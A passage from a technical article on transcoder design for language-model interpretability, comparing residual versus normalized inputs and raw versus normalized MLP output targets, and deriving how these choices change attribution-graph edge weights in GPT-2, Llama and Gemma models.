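Rescaling the training data by a fixed factor per layer does not solve the problem of varying stream lengths, because it scales every length in a layer equally. For their cross-layer transcoders, McDougall and colleagues again use one divisor per layer to bring the mean squared length to 1, and Draye and colleagues estimate a similar factor from the first batches. Lindsey and colleagues give pseudocode that applies `normalize` before the encoder and `unnormalize` after the decoder. They define neither function, but `unnormalize` takes only the prediction as its argument, which suggests a fixed rescaling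 rather than the model's own LayerNorm.

Suppose ten tokens at one layer have residual stream vectors of length 10, except for one of length 90. The mean squared length is 900, so the fixed divisor is 30. After division, the nine shorter vectors have length 0.33 and the longest has length 3. The longest is still nine times as long as the others, and because it raised the divisor, they are well below the intended length of 1.

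After training, McDougall and colleagues fold the divisor into the transcoder's weights so that users can supply unscaled vectors. The encoder could therefore have learned the same function without the divisor, and a fixed scale only makes training easier. Division by each token's own root mean square cannot be folded into the weights this way.

How much the remaining variation matters depends on its spread. Consider a feature without a bias that should return $v$, a value computed from the normalized vector. On the residual input it returns $k\,r\,v$, where $r$ is the root mean square of the stream and $k$ is a constant set by training. If $r$ and $v$ are independent, the best $k$ leaves this share of the squared signal as error:

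$$\min_k\, \mathbb{E}\big[(1-kr)^2\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$$

If the standard deviation of $r$ is 10 percent of its mean, the error is about 1 percent. If the standard deviation is 50 percent of the mean, the error is 20 percent. For the ten tokens above, the error is 64 percent, but it would be zero without the one long token. A few extreme tokens can therefore cause more error than moderate variation among all the others.

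Moderate variation in $r$ also has little effect on thresholds. Suppose a feature should be active when $v$ exceeds 1, and $r$ ranges from 9 to 11. A threshold of 10 on the residual input can give the wrong decision only when $v$ is between about 0.91 and 1.11. If $r$ ranges from 5 to 50, the decision can be wrong when $v$ is anywhere between 0.2 and 2.

A feature's bias is the same for every token, so it cannot adjust for the length of the residual stream vector, but its encoder vector sometimes can. If the extra length of long vectors lies mainly in one direction, a negative encoder weight in that direction raises the effective threshold on those tokens. Otherwise the transcoder needs extra features to cancel the excess.

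These corrections are easiest when the tokens with large norms are few and recognizable, like the first token of a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that the large norm of GPT-2's first token distorted their evaluations, so they put an end-of-text token in front of every prompt and excluded it from attribution. The encoders may not have caused the distortion, because an unusual first token could also distort the scores through its MLP outputs.

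The drawbacks of reading from the residual stream need not be prohibitive. Ameisen and colleagues report that the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model left about 11.5 percent of the MLP outputs unexplained. If that transcoder does read unnormalized vectors, variation in their length caused at most that much error, though the transcoder may also have used some of its features to compensate.

But the language model may make use of the residual vector's length. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that residual norms grow with depth because layers write new information at a larger scale instead of erasing old information. This would raise the normalization denominator and make the old information count for less. A separate encoder at each layer can learn how much old information fades there on average, but with fixed weights on the residual input, it has no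 general way to track how much has faded on a particular token.

### Whether cross-layer transcoders need this input

A cross-layer transcoder differs from a per-layer one in its decoders. The encoders have the same form, and Draye and colleagues use a single encoder equation for both. The extra decoders don't complicate attribution on the normalized input, because the source's contributions are added together before the target feature reads the stream, and the model divides their sum once. With RMSNorm and folded gains, the edge weight is $z_s V_{st}/r$, regardless of how many layers the source has written to.

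McDougall and colleagues compared features across layers in the shared space even though their single-layer transcoders read after the RMSNorm, not directly from the residual stream. They were assembling cross-layer transcoders from these single-layer ones and wanted to avoid choosing the same concept at several layers. For each feature they chose, they looked for similar features in later layers by taking the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

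The cross-layer design weakens one argument for the normalized input, that a replacement should receive the same input as the original part. A feature in layer 3 that helps predict the output of MLP 9 never receives MLP 9's input, whichever vector it reads in layer 3. The length of the stream in layer 3 could help it make that prediction, because later layers will add to the stream and a large component will survive those additions better than a small one. Normalization discards the length. Training two cross-layer transcoders that differ only in their input would show whether the benefit of keeping this information outweighs the errors that come with it.

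## What the transcoder should predict: the raw MLP output or the vector added to the residual stream

An early proposal for transcoders left the prediction target open. In Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates*, four researchers suggested using a sparse network to predict a model's activations at one point from its activations at an earlier point. Under the heading "Predicting Future Activations", they listed three versions they were trying. One predicts the MLP neurons' activations after the nonlinearity from their values before it. Another reads the residual stream before the MLP and predicts "the final output of the MLP layer", which is what most transcoders predict today. The third predicts what an attention layer adds to the residual stream.

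Both MLP versions gave interpretable features, although the researchers could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than SAE features. They saw the main benefit in circuit analysis, because the output weights combine directly with the residual stream and therefore with the inputs of later layers. This holds only for the version that predicts the layer's output, because the other version's predicted neuron activations still have to pass through $W_{\text{out}}$.

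"Some later point" could also mean the residual stream just after the MLP, $x' = x + c$. That would be a poor target, even though the next layer receives exactly that vector.

### Why the target leaves out the stream

The contribution $c$ is usually much shorter than the stream. Lieberum and colleagues describe the output of any one MLP or attention layer as typically a small fraction of the stream. Suppose $x$ has length 100 and $c$ has length 10, at a right angle to $x$. The squared length of $x'$ is then 10,100. A transcoder that predicted $x'$ by copying $x$ perfectly and ignoring the MLP would leave a squared error of 100, about 1 percent of the total, so it would score very well without having learned anything about the MLP. A transcoder that predicted $c$ perfectly but copied $x$ with an error of 10 percent would score no better. Training would therefore reward accurate copying far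 more than accurate imitation of the MLP.

Copying the stream also uses up active features, because the stream carries information from the embedding and every earlier layer, and a sparse transcoder needs active features to pass each part of it on. A researcher could easily mistake these features for something the MLP computed. For example, if an earlier layer has marked the text as French, the transcoder needs a feature that detects this information and writes it back out, even though the MLP didn't compute it.

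A transcoder on the normalized input could not copy $x$. The residual inputs (7, 1) and (14, 2) normalize to the same vector, so the transcoder must make the same prediction for both, although the streams after the MLP differ by (7, 1). A skip transcoder on the residual input could copy $x$ exactly by learning the identity matrix as part of its linear term. Its features would then be fitted to the same values as if the target were $c$, so including the stream in the target would gain nothing.

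Copying errors would also do more damage in the running model. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced either the residual stream or a single layer's output with an SAE's reconstruction. The SAEs missed roughly the same share of the variance in both places, but replacing the stream consistently harmed next-token prediction more. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that even small errors in the stream matter because every later layer depends on it, while a fairly large error in one layer's output is still small next to the whole stream.

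Including the stream in the target would also break the sum of separate contributions that attribution relies on. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky et al.) uses that sum, and compares the transcoder with the MLP's output alone during training. If every transcoder predicted $x'$ instead, its prediction would replace the stream. A feature in layer 3 could then affect one in layer 9 only if the transcoders in layers 4 to 8 all copied what it wrote, each through its own nonlinear features. Calculating that effect would mean tracing it through five approximate copies instead of taking one dot product. Adding the prediction to the stream, as the model does with the MLP's output, would not help, because the sum would contain $x$ twice.

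### Gemma's second normalization

Leaving out the stream settles the target for GPT-2 and Llama, which have no output normalization.

TransformerLens can still change the MLP's output slightly. It has an option that centers the weights that write to the residual stream, so that GPT-2's MLP returns vectors with a mean of zero. The model's predictions stay the same because every later LayerNorm removes the mean, but the predictions of a transcoder trained on the original output would differ from the centered output by that mean. RMSNorm does not remove the mean, so the loading code that Lieberum and colleagues supply for Gemma 2 turns the option off.

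Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 put a second RMSNorm between the MLP and the addition. If $m$ is the raw MLP output, then

$$c = g_{\text{out}} \odot \frac{m}{\mathrm{RMS}(m)}, \qquad x' = x + c$$

The gain $g_{\text{out}}$ belongs to this normalization and is separate from the gain in front of the MLP. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the same step in Gemma's attention layers, where the multiplier is 1 plus the stored weight. A stored weight of zero therefore leaves a coordinate unchanged, and multiplying by the stored weights directly gives the wrong vector.

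Such normalizations can also be optional. MaxText, a library for training language models, makes the normalization after attention a configuration setting in its Gemma 4 code, so checking a model's configuration is safer than relying on its family name.

If the raw output is (1, 7) and the gain is 1 everywhere, the root mean square is 5, and dividing by it gives a contribution of (0.2, 1.4). If a researcher trains a transcoder on the raw output and adds its predictions directly to the residual stream, those predictions are five times too long. A raw output of (2, 14) gives the same contribution, but the predictions are ten times too long. The factor changes from token to token, so no fixed rescaling can correct it.

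The reverse mistake is harder to notice. A transcoder trained on the contribution predicts (0.2, 1.4). If a researcher inserts it where the MLP returns its raw output, the prediction is five times too short, but Gemma then normalizes it. Its root mean square is already 1, so with unit gain it comes out unchanged, and the model receives the right vector only by coincidence. With a gain of (2, 1), the correct contribution is (0.4, 1.4), but normalizing it again applies the gain a second time and gives about (0.78, 1.36). The model might still predict text fairly well, and the researcher could blame the transcoder for the remaining damage.

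Reconstruction error shows both mistakes more clearly. For the raw output (1, 7) with unit gain, a perfect prediction of the contribution has a squared error equal to 64 percent of the raw output's squared length when scored against the raw output, while a perfect prediction of the raw output has a squared error 16 times the contribution's squared length when scored against the contribution.

The gain of the normalization before the MLP can be folded into $W_{\text{in}}$, the next matrix, but folding cannot remove the normalization after the MLP. The model adds that normalization's output to a residual stream that also contains other layers' contributions, so no later matrix applies to this output alone. Folding the gain backward into $W_{\text{out}}$ also fails, because it would change the root mean square that the normalization divides by. Lieberum and colleagues note in their loading code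 that Gemma 2's post-MLP normalization cannot be folded.

### What each target makes easier

The contribution suits circuit tracing because each feature's output is added to the stream without further processing. In *Norms of decoder weights*, a discussion thread about the transcoders that Lieberum and colleagues trained, sjgerstner checked one transcoder per layer and found that every decoder vector had a length of 1, up to rounding. A Google team member replied that training keeps the lengths there. If the target is the contribution, a feature's activation therefore equals the length of the vector it adds to the stream, whereas if the target were the raw output, the model would first divide that vector by a number that depends on the token.

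Interventions are also more predictable when the transcoder predicts the vector added to the residual stream, because its prediction isn't normalized before being added. Suppose instead that a transcoder without an output bias predicts the raw output, and a researcher doubles all its active features. Its prediction doubles, but the output normalization divides by twice as much, so the residual stream does not change. Changing a single feature does have an effect, but its size depends on everything else the MLP writes on that token. Tracing that effect backward requires freezing the denominators of both the input and output normalizations.

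Training on the contribution also gives a more sensible loss. The raw outputs (1, 7) and (10, 70) lead to the same contribution, but if a transcoder makes the same relative mistake on both, the squared error on the raw output is 100 times as large for the second. Training on raw outputs would therefore concentrate on the tokens with long raw outputs, even though Gemma discards that length.

A transcoder that predicts the vector added to the residual stream has to reproduce the second normalization as well as the MLP. Suppose some neurons write 7 along the second axis, and the raw output is (1, 7), with a root mean square of 5. If other neurons add 16 along the first axis, the raw output becomes (17, 7), with a root mean square of 13. The second coordinate of the vector added to the residual stream falls from 1.4 to 0.54, although the neurons that write it have not changed. A transcoder feature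 that imitates those neurons then needs a lower activation, or other features have to cancel part of what it writes. If the transcoder predicted the raw output instead, the feature's activation could stay the same.

The linear term of a skip transcoder also becomes less useful. Even if an MLP were exactly linear, dividing its output by its own root mean square would make the vector added to the residual stream a nonlinear function of the MLP's input. The sparse features would have to model part of that nonlinearity.

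When a transcoder predicts the raw MLP output, the model's own normalization can correct some of its errors. A penalty on activations tends to make predictions too short. If the transcoder predicts (0.8, 5.6) instead of (1, 7), for example, the second normalization still returns (0.2, 1.4). A transcoder that predicts the contribution has its short predictions added to the residual stream uncorrected.

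The raw output is also what a plain hook on the MLP module returns, and it lies in the same space as the MLP's output weights, so researchers can compare a feature's decoder vector directly with a neuron's column of $W_{\text{out}}$. If the transcoder predicts the contribution, they must first multiply the column by $g_{\text{out}}$. For example, with a gain of (1, 3), a neuron with the output vector (1, 1) writes in the direction (1, 3). A feature that copied this neuron perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.89 with the original column.

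This affects how to interpret a comparison by Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They used cosine similarity to compare the decoder vectors of a Gemma Scope transcoder for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with the output vectors of the MLP's 9,216 neurons. Of the transcoder's 16,384 features, 527 had a similarity above 0.9 with at least one neuron, while 66 percent were below 0.3 with every neuron. They suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' features into simpler ones or learned features that the MLP does not have.

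Ye and colleagues apply Gemma 2's output normalization elsewhere, when they rebuild the MLP's output from its neurons, but they do not specify whether they applied the gain in the cosine comparison. If they left it out, the similarities are somewhat too low. For a typical vector, the cosine between its versions before and after the gain is about the mean of the gain divided by its root mean square. The 527 close matches suggest that this ratio is around 0.9 or higher, unless those neurons are unusual. Omitting the gain could therefore have pushed some perfect copies below the 0.9 threshold, but it is unlikely to explain why two thirds of the features fall below 0.3.

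For tracing circuits through Gemma, the vector added to the residual stream is the better default target, because researchers mostly want to know what a feature does to later layers. The raw output makes more sense for questions about the MLP's own weights. Researchers can also convert a predicted raw output into a prediction of the added vector by applying the model's normalization, but they can't recover the raw output's length from the added vector.

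### What "output" meant in Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues precisely specified the input of their Gemma 2 transcoders but described the target only as "the MLP sublayer's output". That phrase would have been clear enough for GPT-2, but in Gemma 2 it could mean either the vector that the MLP module returns or the vector that the whole sublayer, including its second normalization, adds to the residual stream.

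Several passages in the paper suggest the second reading. The caption to its diagram of a Gemma 2 block places an RMSNorm at the start and end of each MLP block. Lieberum and colleagues also state that they trained their MLP SAEs on outputs after the RMSNorm, and that they trained the transcoders the same way except for the encoder's initialization and a bias, neither of which affects where the target comes from. But a reader would have to combine remarks from the main text and an appendix to work this out.

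An early version of the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* was no clearer. It mentioned only the input and output of the MLP sublayers and referred readers to the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues. That paper could not settle the question because it covers GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no second normalization.

Google later added a section to the card called "Transcoder Input/Output Clarification", which acknowledges "some discussion" about the exact points. It defines the target with an equation for the block:

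`post_mlp_resid = post_att_resid + mlp_output`

The transcoder reconstructs `mlp_output` in this equation, which the card says comes "after the post-MLP RMSNorm in Gemma", so the target is the MLP contribution. The equation identifies the target more clearly than the variable's name, which many programmers would also use for the raw output. In the thread about decoder norms, a Google team member referred users to the same section of the card. Older copies lack this section, so anyone who finds only the short description will need the current card.

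Descriptions of the Gemma 3 transcoders are ambiguous in the same way. McDougall and colleagues define the target as "the MLP's output", and *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's model card for one of the sets, uses "MLP outputs" for the cross-layer transcoders. The target is probably the vector added to the residual stream again. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the earlier training method and describe it in detail only where it differs, and they mention no change of target. They also state that their MLP SAEs use outputs after the RMSNorm.

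Hook names can also be ambiguous. Neuronpedia's *41-GEMMASCOPE-MLP-131K* lists one of the Gemma 2 SAEs under `blocks.41.hook_mlp_out`, a name that could equally describe the raw MLP output. Lieberum and colleagues trained that SAE after the second normalization, so "mlp_out" there refers to the vector added to the residual stream.

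## How the reading points change attribution between features

On a given prompt, an edge weight is the amount one feature adds directly to another feature's value before its activation function. Researchers collect these weights into an attribution graph, which shows which earlier features made a later one active. The calculation depends on both the transcoders' input and their target, so a researcher who gets either one wrong can get edges with the wrong size, order or even sign.

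### Deriving the edge weight

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, on the same token. The source has activation $z_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and the target has encoder vector $e_t$. If the transcoders read the residual input and predict the MLP contribution, the edge weight is the source's activation times the virtual weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s)$$

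If the target reads the normalized input instead, the model first centers the stream (in LayerNorm only), divides it and multiplies it by the gain $g$. Write $C$ for the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its coordinates, and $r$ for the divisor, which is the standard deviation in LayerNorm and the root mean square in RMSNorm. Then

$$e_t \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{e_t\cdot(g\odot Cx)}{r} + e_t\cdot b = \frac{\tilde e_t\cdot x}{r} + e_t\cdot b, \qquad \tilde e_t = C(g\odot e_t)$$

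The second step works because $C$ is symmetric, so it can act on either side of the dot product. For RMSNorm, $C$ and the bias $b$ drop out. The vector $\tilde e_t$ depends only on weights, so a researcher can compute it once per feature. The divisor $r$ depends on the prompt, and partly on the source. Freezing $r$ at its value on the prompt makes the expression linear in $x$, and the source's share is then $z_s\,(\tilde e_t\cdot d_s)/r$.

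The target of the transcoder matters in models such as Gemma 2, which normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. If the source's transcoder predicts the raw output $m$, the model still has to divide the source's vector by $q = \mathrm{RMS}(m)$ and multiply it by the output gain $g_{\text{out}}$. Both belong to the source's layer, and $q$ also to its token. Freezing $q$ as well gives four formulas:

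| Input | Target | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| Residual input | MLP contribution | $z_s\,(e_t\cdot d_s)$ |
| Normalized input | MLP contribution | $z_s\,(\tilde e_t\cdot d_s)\,/\,r$ |
| Residual input | Raw MLP output | $z_s\,(e_t\cdot(g_{\text{out}}\odot d_s))\,/\,q$ |
| Normalized input | Raw MLP output | $z_s\,(\tilde e_t\cdot(g_{\text{out}}\odot d_s))\,/\,(q\,r)$ |

In a model without output normalization, the last two rows reduce to the first two.

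Researchers often compute these numbers with a backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues run one through the original model with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalization denominators, so that only linear operations remain. They start from the target's encoder vector and take the dot product of the resulting gradient with each source's decoder vectors. A single pass gives the edges from every source into that target. The same procedure produces any row of the table if the pass starts at the vector the encoder reads and ends at the vector the decoder predicts. Their printed formula starts at the residual stream, so for a transcoder that reads the normalized input, the pass has to start at the normalized input instead, or the edges will lack the normalization's gain and divisor.

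*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* uses a more manual method. It follows a path backward one component at a time and multiplies the current feature vector by an estimated constant for each LayerNorm, which is a ratio of vector lengths. Earlier arguments and experiments by Nanda and by Dunefsky and Cohan support this approximation. The paper prints the ratio inverted. For the stream (7, 1), using the ratio as printed would turn an edge of 4 into 20 instead of 0.8.

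The length of the stream vector divided by the length of the LayerNorm output equals the LayerNorm divisor only if the gain is 1, the bias is zero and the stream has a mean of zero. For example, the vector (3, −1, 1, 5) has length 6, and LayerNorm with unit gain and no bias returns a vector of length 2. The ratio is 3, but the model divides by the standard deviation, which is 2.24. Folding the gain and centering the weights that write to the stream removes this discrepancy, but reading the divisor directly from the forward pass is simpler.

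### Gain and centering

The gain is easy to forget, but it scales each coordinate differently, so omitting it can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose the decoder vector is (2, −1), the encoder vector is (1, 1) and the gain is (0.5, 2). Without the gain, the dot product is 1, so the source seems to promote the target. With the gain, it is 1 − 2 = −1, so the source inhibits the target.

Centering can also change which source contributes more. For example, if the encoder vector is (1, 0) and two equally active sources have decoder vectors (3, 1) and (2, −2), their dot products with the encoder vector are 3 and 2 before centering. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 2 from (3, 1), giving (1, −1), and does not change (2, −2), whose mean is zero. The dot products are then 1 and 2, so the first source contributes half as much as the second. If the model's MLP outputs already have a mean of zero,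 the decoder vectors should have almost no mean to remove.

Mistakes of this kind affect every prompt in the same way, so averaging over prompts does not expose them. They show up when you add all the contributions to a target on a single token, including the biases and the transcoders' reconstruction errors. The total should equal the target's value before its activation function. Ameisen and colleagues state this property for their graphs, but their printed sum runs over the weights $w_{s\to t}$ when it should run over the edges, which include the source activations.

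### Which comparisons the divisors affect

All the sources of one target feature on a token share the input divisor $r$, so leaving it out does not change their order. It does distort comparisons between different targets, because $r$ usually grows with depth and edges computed without it tend to be most inflated in late layers. Ameisen and colleagues have on the order of a hundred active features per token, and a graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Their default pruning settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose 20 percent of the behavior explained. If a pruning rule compares edges from different parts of the graph, omitting $r$ changes which ones it keeps. Dividing each target's incoming edges by the sum of their absolute values cancels $r$ and prevents this.

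Omitting the LayerNorm divisors can change the rankings in the search algorithm from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. At each step, the algorithm finds the strongest contributors to the current feature, then keeps only the strongest paths overall. The second comparison needs the divisors because it mixes different targets. The first needs some of them too, because it ranks attention heads alongside transcoder features, and each head reads the residual stream through its own LayerNorm. Without that LayerNorm's divisor, the head's score is too large by that factor relative to a feature that writes directly to the target. The published pseudocode omits these constants, so a literal reimplementation would favor paths through attention wherever the divisor is above 1.

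The output divisor $q$ can change the ranking of sources because it differs between source layers. Suppose two sources write raw MLP outputs, and the product $z_s\,(\tilde e_t\cdot(g_{\text{out}}\odot d_s))$ is 6 for the source in layer 3 and 2 for the source in layer 8. The layer 3 source looks three times as important. But if $q$ is 10 in layer 3 and 2 in layer 8, their contributions before division by the shared input divisor are 0.6 and 1, so the order reverses. Only sources in the same layer and on the same token are guaranteed to keep their relative order.

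The problem would be worse for a cross-layer transcoder that predicted raw outputs. Each of a feature's decoder vectors would have a different $q$, so the virtual weight between two features would change from prompt to prompt even with the residual input. If a feature's decoder vectors for two layers have dot products of 3 and −2 with the target's encoder vector, output divisors of 3 and 1 give a total of −1, while divisors of 1 and 2 give a total of 2, so the connection would be inhibitory on one prompt and excitatory on another.

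When the source and target are on different tokens, an attention head has to carry the source's vector from one to the other. With the head's attention pattern frozen, this step is linear as well. If the head gives the source's token an attention weight $\alpha$ and applies the matrix $W_{OV}$ to what it reads there, the edge for transcoders that read the normalized input and predict the contribution is

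$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,\frac{\alpha\;\tilde e_t\cdot W_{OV}\,(g_{\text{att}}\odot C d_s)}{r_{\text{att}}\; r}$$

where $g_{\text{att}}$ and $r_{\text{att}}$ belong to the normalization before attention, at the source's token. A transcoder on the residual input removes $r$ and the target's gain from this formula but leaves $r_{\text{att}}$, so its edges through attention still depend on the prompt in two ways, through the divisor and through $\alpha$. Sources on different tokens have different values of $r_{\text{att}}$, which can change their order. If the model also normalizes the attention layer's output, as Gemma 2 does, the formula needs another divisor. Even so, the part that depends only on weights can be informative. In GPT-2 small, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* examined how the model completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. The strongest weights-only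 connections into the relevant layer 10 features, through one attention head in layer 9, came from first-layer features that respond to two-digit numbers.

### Token-embedding scores

The same paper also scores every vocabulary token against a feature by taking the dot product of the token's embedding with the feature's encoder vector, and calls the result a de-embedding. For one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests the feature responds to Eastern European surnames.

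The divisor matters even with only one target feature, because the list compares different tokens, and each would produce a different stream with its own divisor. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (4, 4) and (3, 0), and the encoder vector is (1, 0). The plain scores are 4 and 3. If each embedding were the whole stream, RMSNorm would divide them by 4 and 2.12, giving 1 and 1.41, and the order would reverse. Plain scores therefore favor tokens with long embeddings when the transcoder reads the normalized input. When it reads the residual input, they give the embedding's own contribution exactly.

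For a first-layer feature, dividing each score by the root mean square of the token's embedding is a reasonable correction, although position embeddings and the first attention layer also affect the stream. In later layers, the embedding is a small part of the stream, and no single divisor works for a token in every context.

The uncorrected scores can still be good enough to identify a feature. In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 small responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They used its activations on hidden prompts, the edges and the token scores of first-layer features. These pointed to an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and then a semicolon, so they guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations. The text that activated it most confirmed the guess. Their transcoders read after LayerNorm, so the scores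 lacked the divisor, but this did not prevent the right conclusion. However, a qualitative guess needs only roughly the right tokens near the top of each list.

### How much the divisor varies

If $r$ were nearly the same on every token at a given layer, most of these complications would disappear, because one average value per layer would be enough. Wang (2026) comes close to this question in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, which uses only weights to score how well each component's output lines up with what each later component reads, in seven models from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. Wang notes that once the gain and centering are folded into the weights, only the scalar $1/\sigma(x)$ still depends on the prompt. Its variation adds uncertainty to the strength of every step in a longer path. Wang says the size of this uncertainty depends on the spread of $\sigma(x)$, but does not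 measure that spread.

The uncertainty can build up quickly. If the divisor is 20 percent above its average at each of three steps, a path is $1/1.2^3$, or 58 percent, as strong as the average divisors would imply. The deviations are unlikely to cancel along a path on one token because the stream is a running sum, so a vector that is unusually long in one layer will often still be long a few layers later.

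Some indirect evidence comes from vision and protein models. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how extreme a layer's outlier coordinates are, both on the original vectors and after normalizing each token separately. It finds that the two values are close when token vectors have similar lengths and far apart when they do not. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the normalized value was typically 5.3 times the original and up to 16.9 times in some layers. In the protein model ESM3, it was typically only 1.1 times the original. These ratios suggest that the spread of the divisor depends heavily on the model, though they do not measure that spread directly. Anyone who plans to use a single average divisor should first record $r$ for a few thousand tokens at each layer, and look at the first token of the prompt and any special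 tokens separately.

### Error nodes and biases

A transcoder never predicts the MLP's output perfectly, and the error also reaches later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error node for each token and layer, which contributes the difference $\varepsilon$ between the real output and the prediction. Its edge into a target has the same form as a feature's, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $z_s d_s$. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains them. The decoder biases also enter the stream as constant vectors and need the same treatment. The encoder bias and the LayerNorm term $e_t \cdot b$ add fixed amounts to the target itself.

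With error nodes, a graph accounts for every feature's value exactly, whatever the transcoder reads or predicts. The reading points affect how much of that value comes from the error nodes. If a transcoder on the residual input approximates the normalization badly, the mismatch goes into $\varepsilon$. The edges between features then look simple and fixed, but uninterpretable error nodes contribute a larger share of each target's value. A comparison of two designs should therefore include the share that comes from features as well as the simplicity of the edges.

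When the transcoder predicts the raw MLP output, the frozen graph can also attribute part of the contribution to an error that would have no effect on the running model. Suppose the MLP returns (1, 7) and the transcoder predicts (0.8, 5.6), so the error is (0.2, 1.4). To split the model's contribution exactly, the researcher must divide both parts by 5, the divisor for the real output. The features then contribute (0.16, 1.12) and the error node contributes (0.04, 0.28), one fifth of the total. But the prediction is only too short, and Gemma's normalization would rescale it to match the normalized real output.

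### The extra path in a skip transcoder

The linear term of a skip transcoder, $W_{\text{skip}}u$, opens another route between features. The source writes to the stream, the skip term of an MLP between the two features reads that vector and writes a transformed copy, and the target reads both. For transcoders that read the normalized input of an RMSNorm model and predict the contribution, the edge with a single intermediate layer $k$ is

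$$A_{s\to t} = \frac{z_s}{r}\;\tilde e_t\cdot\left(d_s + \frac{W_{\text{skip}}^{k}\,(g_k\odot d_s)}{r_k}\right)$$

Each intermediate layer adds another factor and doubles the number of routes. Ten such layers give 1,024 routes on the same token, although a backward pass sums them without listing them.

The earlier result about rankings only partly holds because of the intermediate divisor $r_k$. For example, two sources may have the same activation, but one reaches the target only directly, with a dot product of 3, while the other has a direct dot product of 1 and another 8 through the skip term, before division by $r_k$. Their totals are 3 and 5 when $r_k$ is 2, but 3 and 2 when $r_k$ is 8. Their order can therefore change from prompt to prompt, even though they share the same final divisor $r$. On the residual input, the skip term would be a fixed matrix with no divisor, so the expression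 would depend only on weights and the source's activation.

A researcher can also avoid the extra routes by treating each skip term's output as a constant source, much like an error node. Blocking gradients at the MLP outputs, as Ameisen and colleagues do for ordinary transcoders, has this effect. The edges still add up to the target's value if the graph includes the skip terms as sources, but the graph cannot show which earlier features contributed through them.

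### A frozen edge is not the effect of removing its source

An edge weight measures how much of a feature's current value came from a source. Because of normalization, this differs from how far the value would fall without that source. Suppose the residual stream at the target is (7, 1), of which the source wrote (4, 0), and the target's encoder vector is (1, 0), with unit gain and no bias. RMSNorm divides (7, 1) by 5, so a target that reads the normalized input has the value 1.4, and its frozen edge from the source is 4/5 = 0.8.

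Removing the source leaves the stream at (3, 1). Its root mean square is 2.24, so the new normalized vector is (1.34, 0.45). The target's value falls from 1.40 to 1.34, a drop of 0.06 instead of 0.8. The table also shows the effect of making the source five times as strong, so that it writes (20, 0) and the stream becomes (23, 1).

| Value of the target feature | Original | Source removed | Source five times as strong |
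|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized input, frozen denominator | 1.40 | 0.60 | 4.60 |
| Normalized input, recomputed denominator | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Residual input | 7 | 3 | 23 |

In two dimensions, no coordinate of an RMS-normalized vector can exceed 1.414, so the fivefold increase barely changes the real value. With the denominator frozen, the predicted value more than triples.

A frozen graph can also miss an effect entirely. For a second target with the encoder vector (0, 1), the frozen edge from this source is zero because the source wrote nothing along the second axis. But removing the source raises that target's value from 0.20 to 0.45, because the model then divides the unchanged second coordinate by a smaller number.

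With the residual input, the edge is 4 and removing the source lowers the feature's value by exactly 4, so the attribution describes the transcoder accurately. However, the coordinate that reaches the real MLP falls by only 4 percent, while the feature meant to imitate the MLP's response falls by 57 percent. If the feature had a threshold of 5, it would switch off, although a neuron reading the same axis would hardly respond. Using the residual input has therefore moved the error from the attribution to the transcoder. The error node compensates for this error on the original prompt, but it keeps its old value after the source is removed, so it cannot correct the transcoder's new prediction.

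The two designs make the same proportional mistake here. The frozen value falls from 1.40 to 0.60 and the residual-input value from 7 to 3, both by 57 percent. Freezing the denominator in effect turns the normalized input into a rescaled residual input for that prompt. What the normalized input offers in addition is the option to unfreeze the denominator and get the right answer. For RMSNorm this takes one extra number. If $h$ is the target's value before its bias, $A$ is the frozen edge and $w$ is the vector the source wrote, then removing the source changes the value to

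$$h' = \frac{h - A}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lVert x - w\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.447, and dividing 0.6 by 0.447 gives 1.34. This correction covers only the direct effect, not the changes that other layers make in response.

The example is deliberately extreme, because the source wrote more than half of the stream. In a real model, a feature might write a vector of length 5 into a stream of length 100. If that vector is at a right angle to the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream by only 0.13 percent, so freezing the denominator is almost exact. Removing fifty such features at once, all at right angles to one another and to the rest, shortens the stream by about 6.5 percent. Frozen edges are therefore more trustworthy for single features that write vectors of ordinary length than for large groups or for features that write very long vectors.

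Using ordinary gradients, with the denominator unfrozen, would not solve the problem. The gradient of the normalized value with respect to the source's contribution is 0.004, so multiplying it by the 4 that the source wrote gives an edge of 0.016. The rest of the stream gets −0.016, which cancels it. The contributions sum to zero on every prompt because scaling the whole stream does not change the normalized vector, so they cannot explain a value of 1.4. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves a related property of normalization, that if a function's output does not depend on the scale of its input, its derivative shrinks in inverse proportion to that scale. Frozen edges reflect this through division by $r$, but edges on the residual input do not.

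### Testing edges by perturbation

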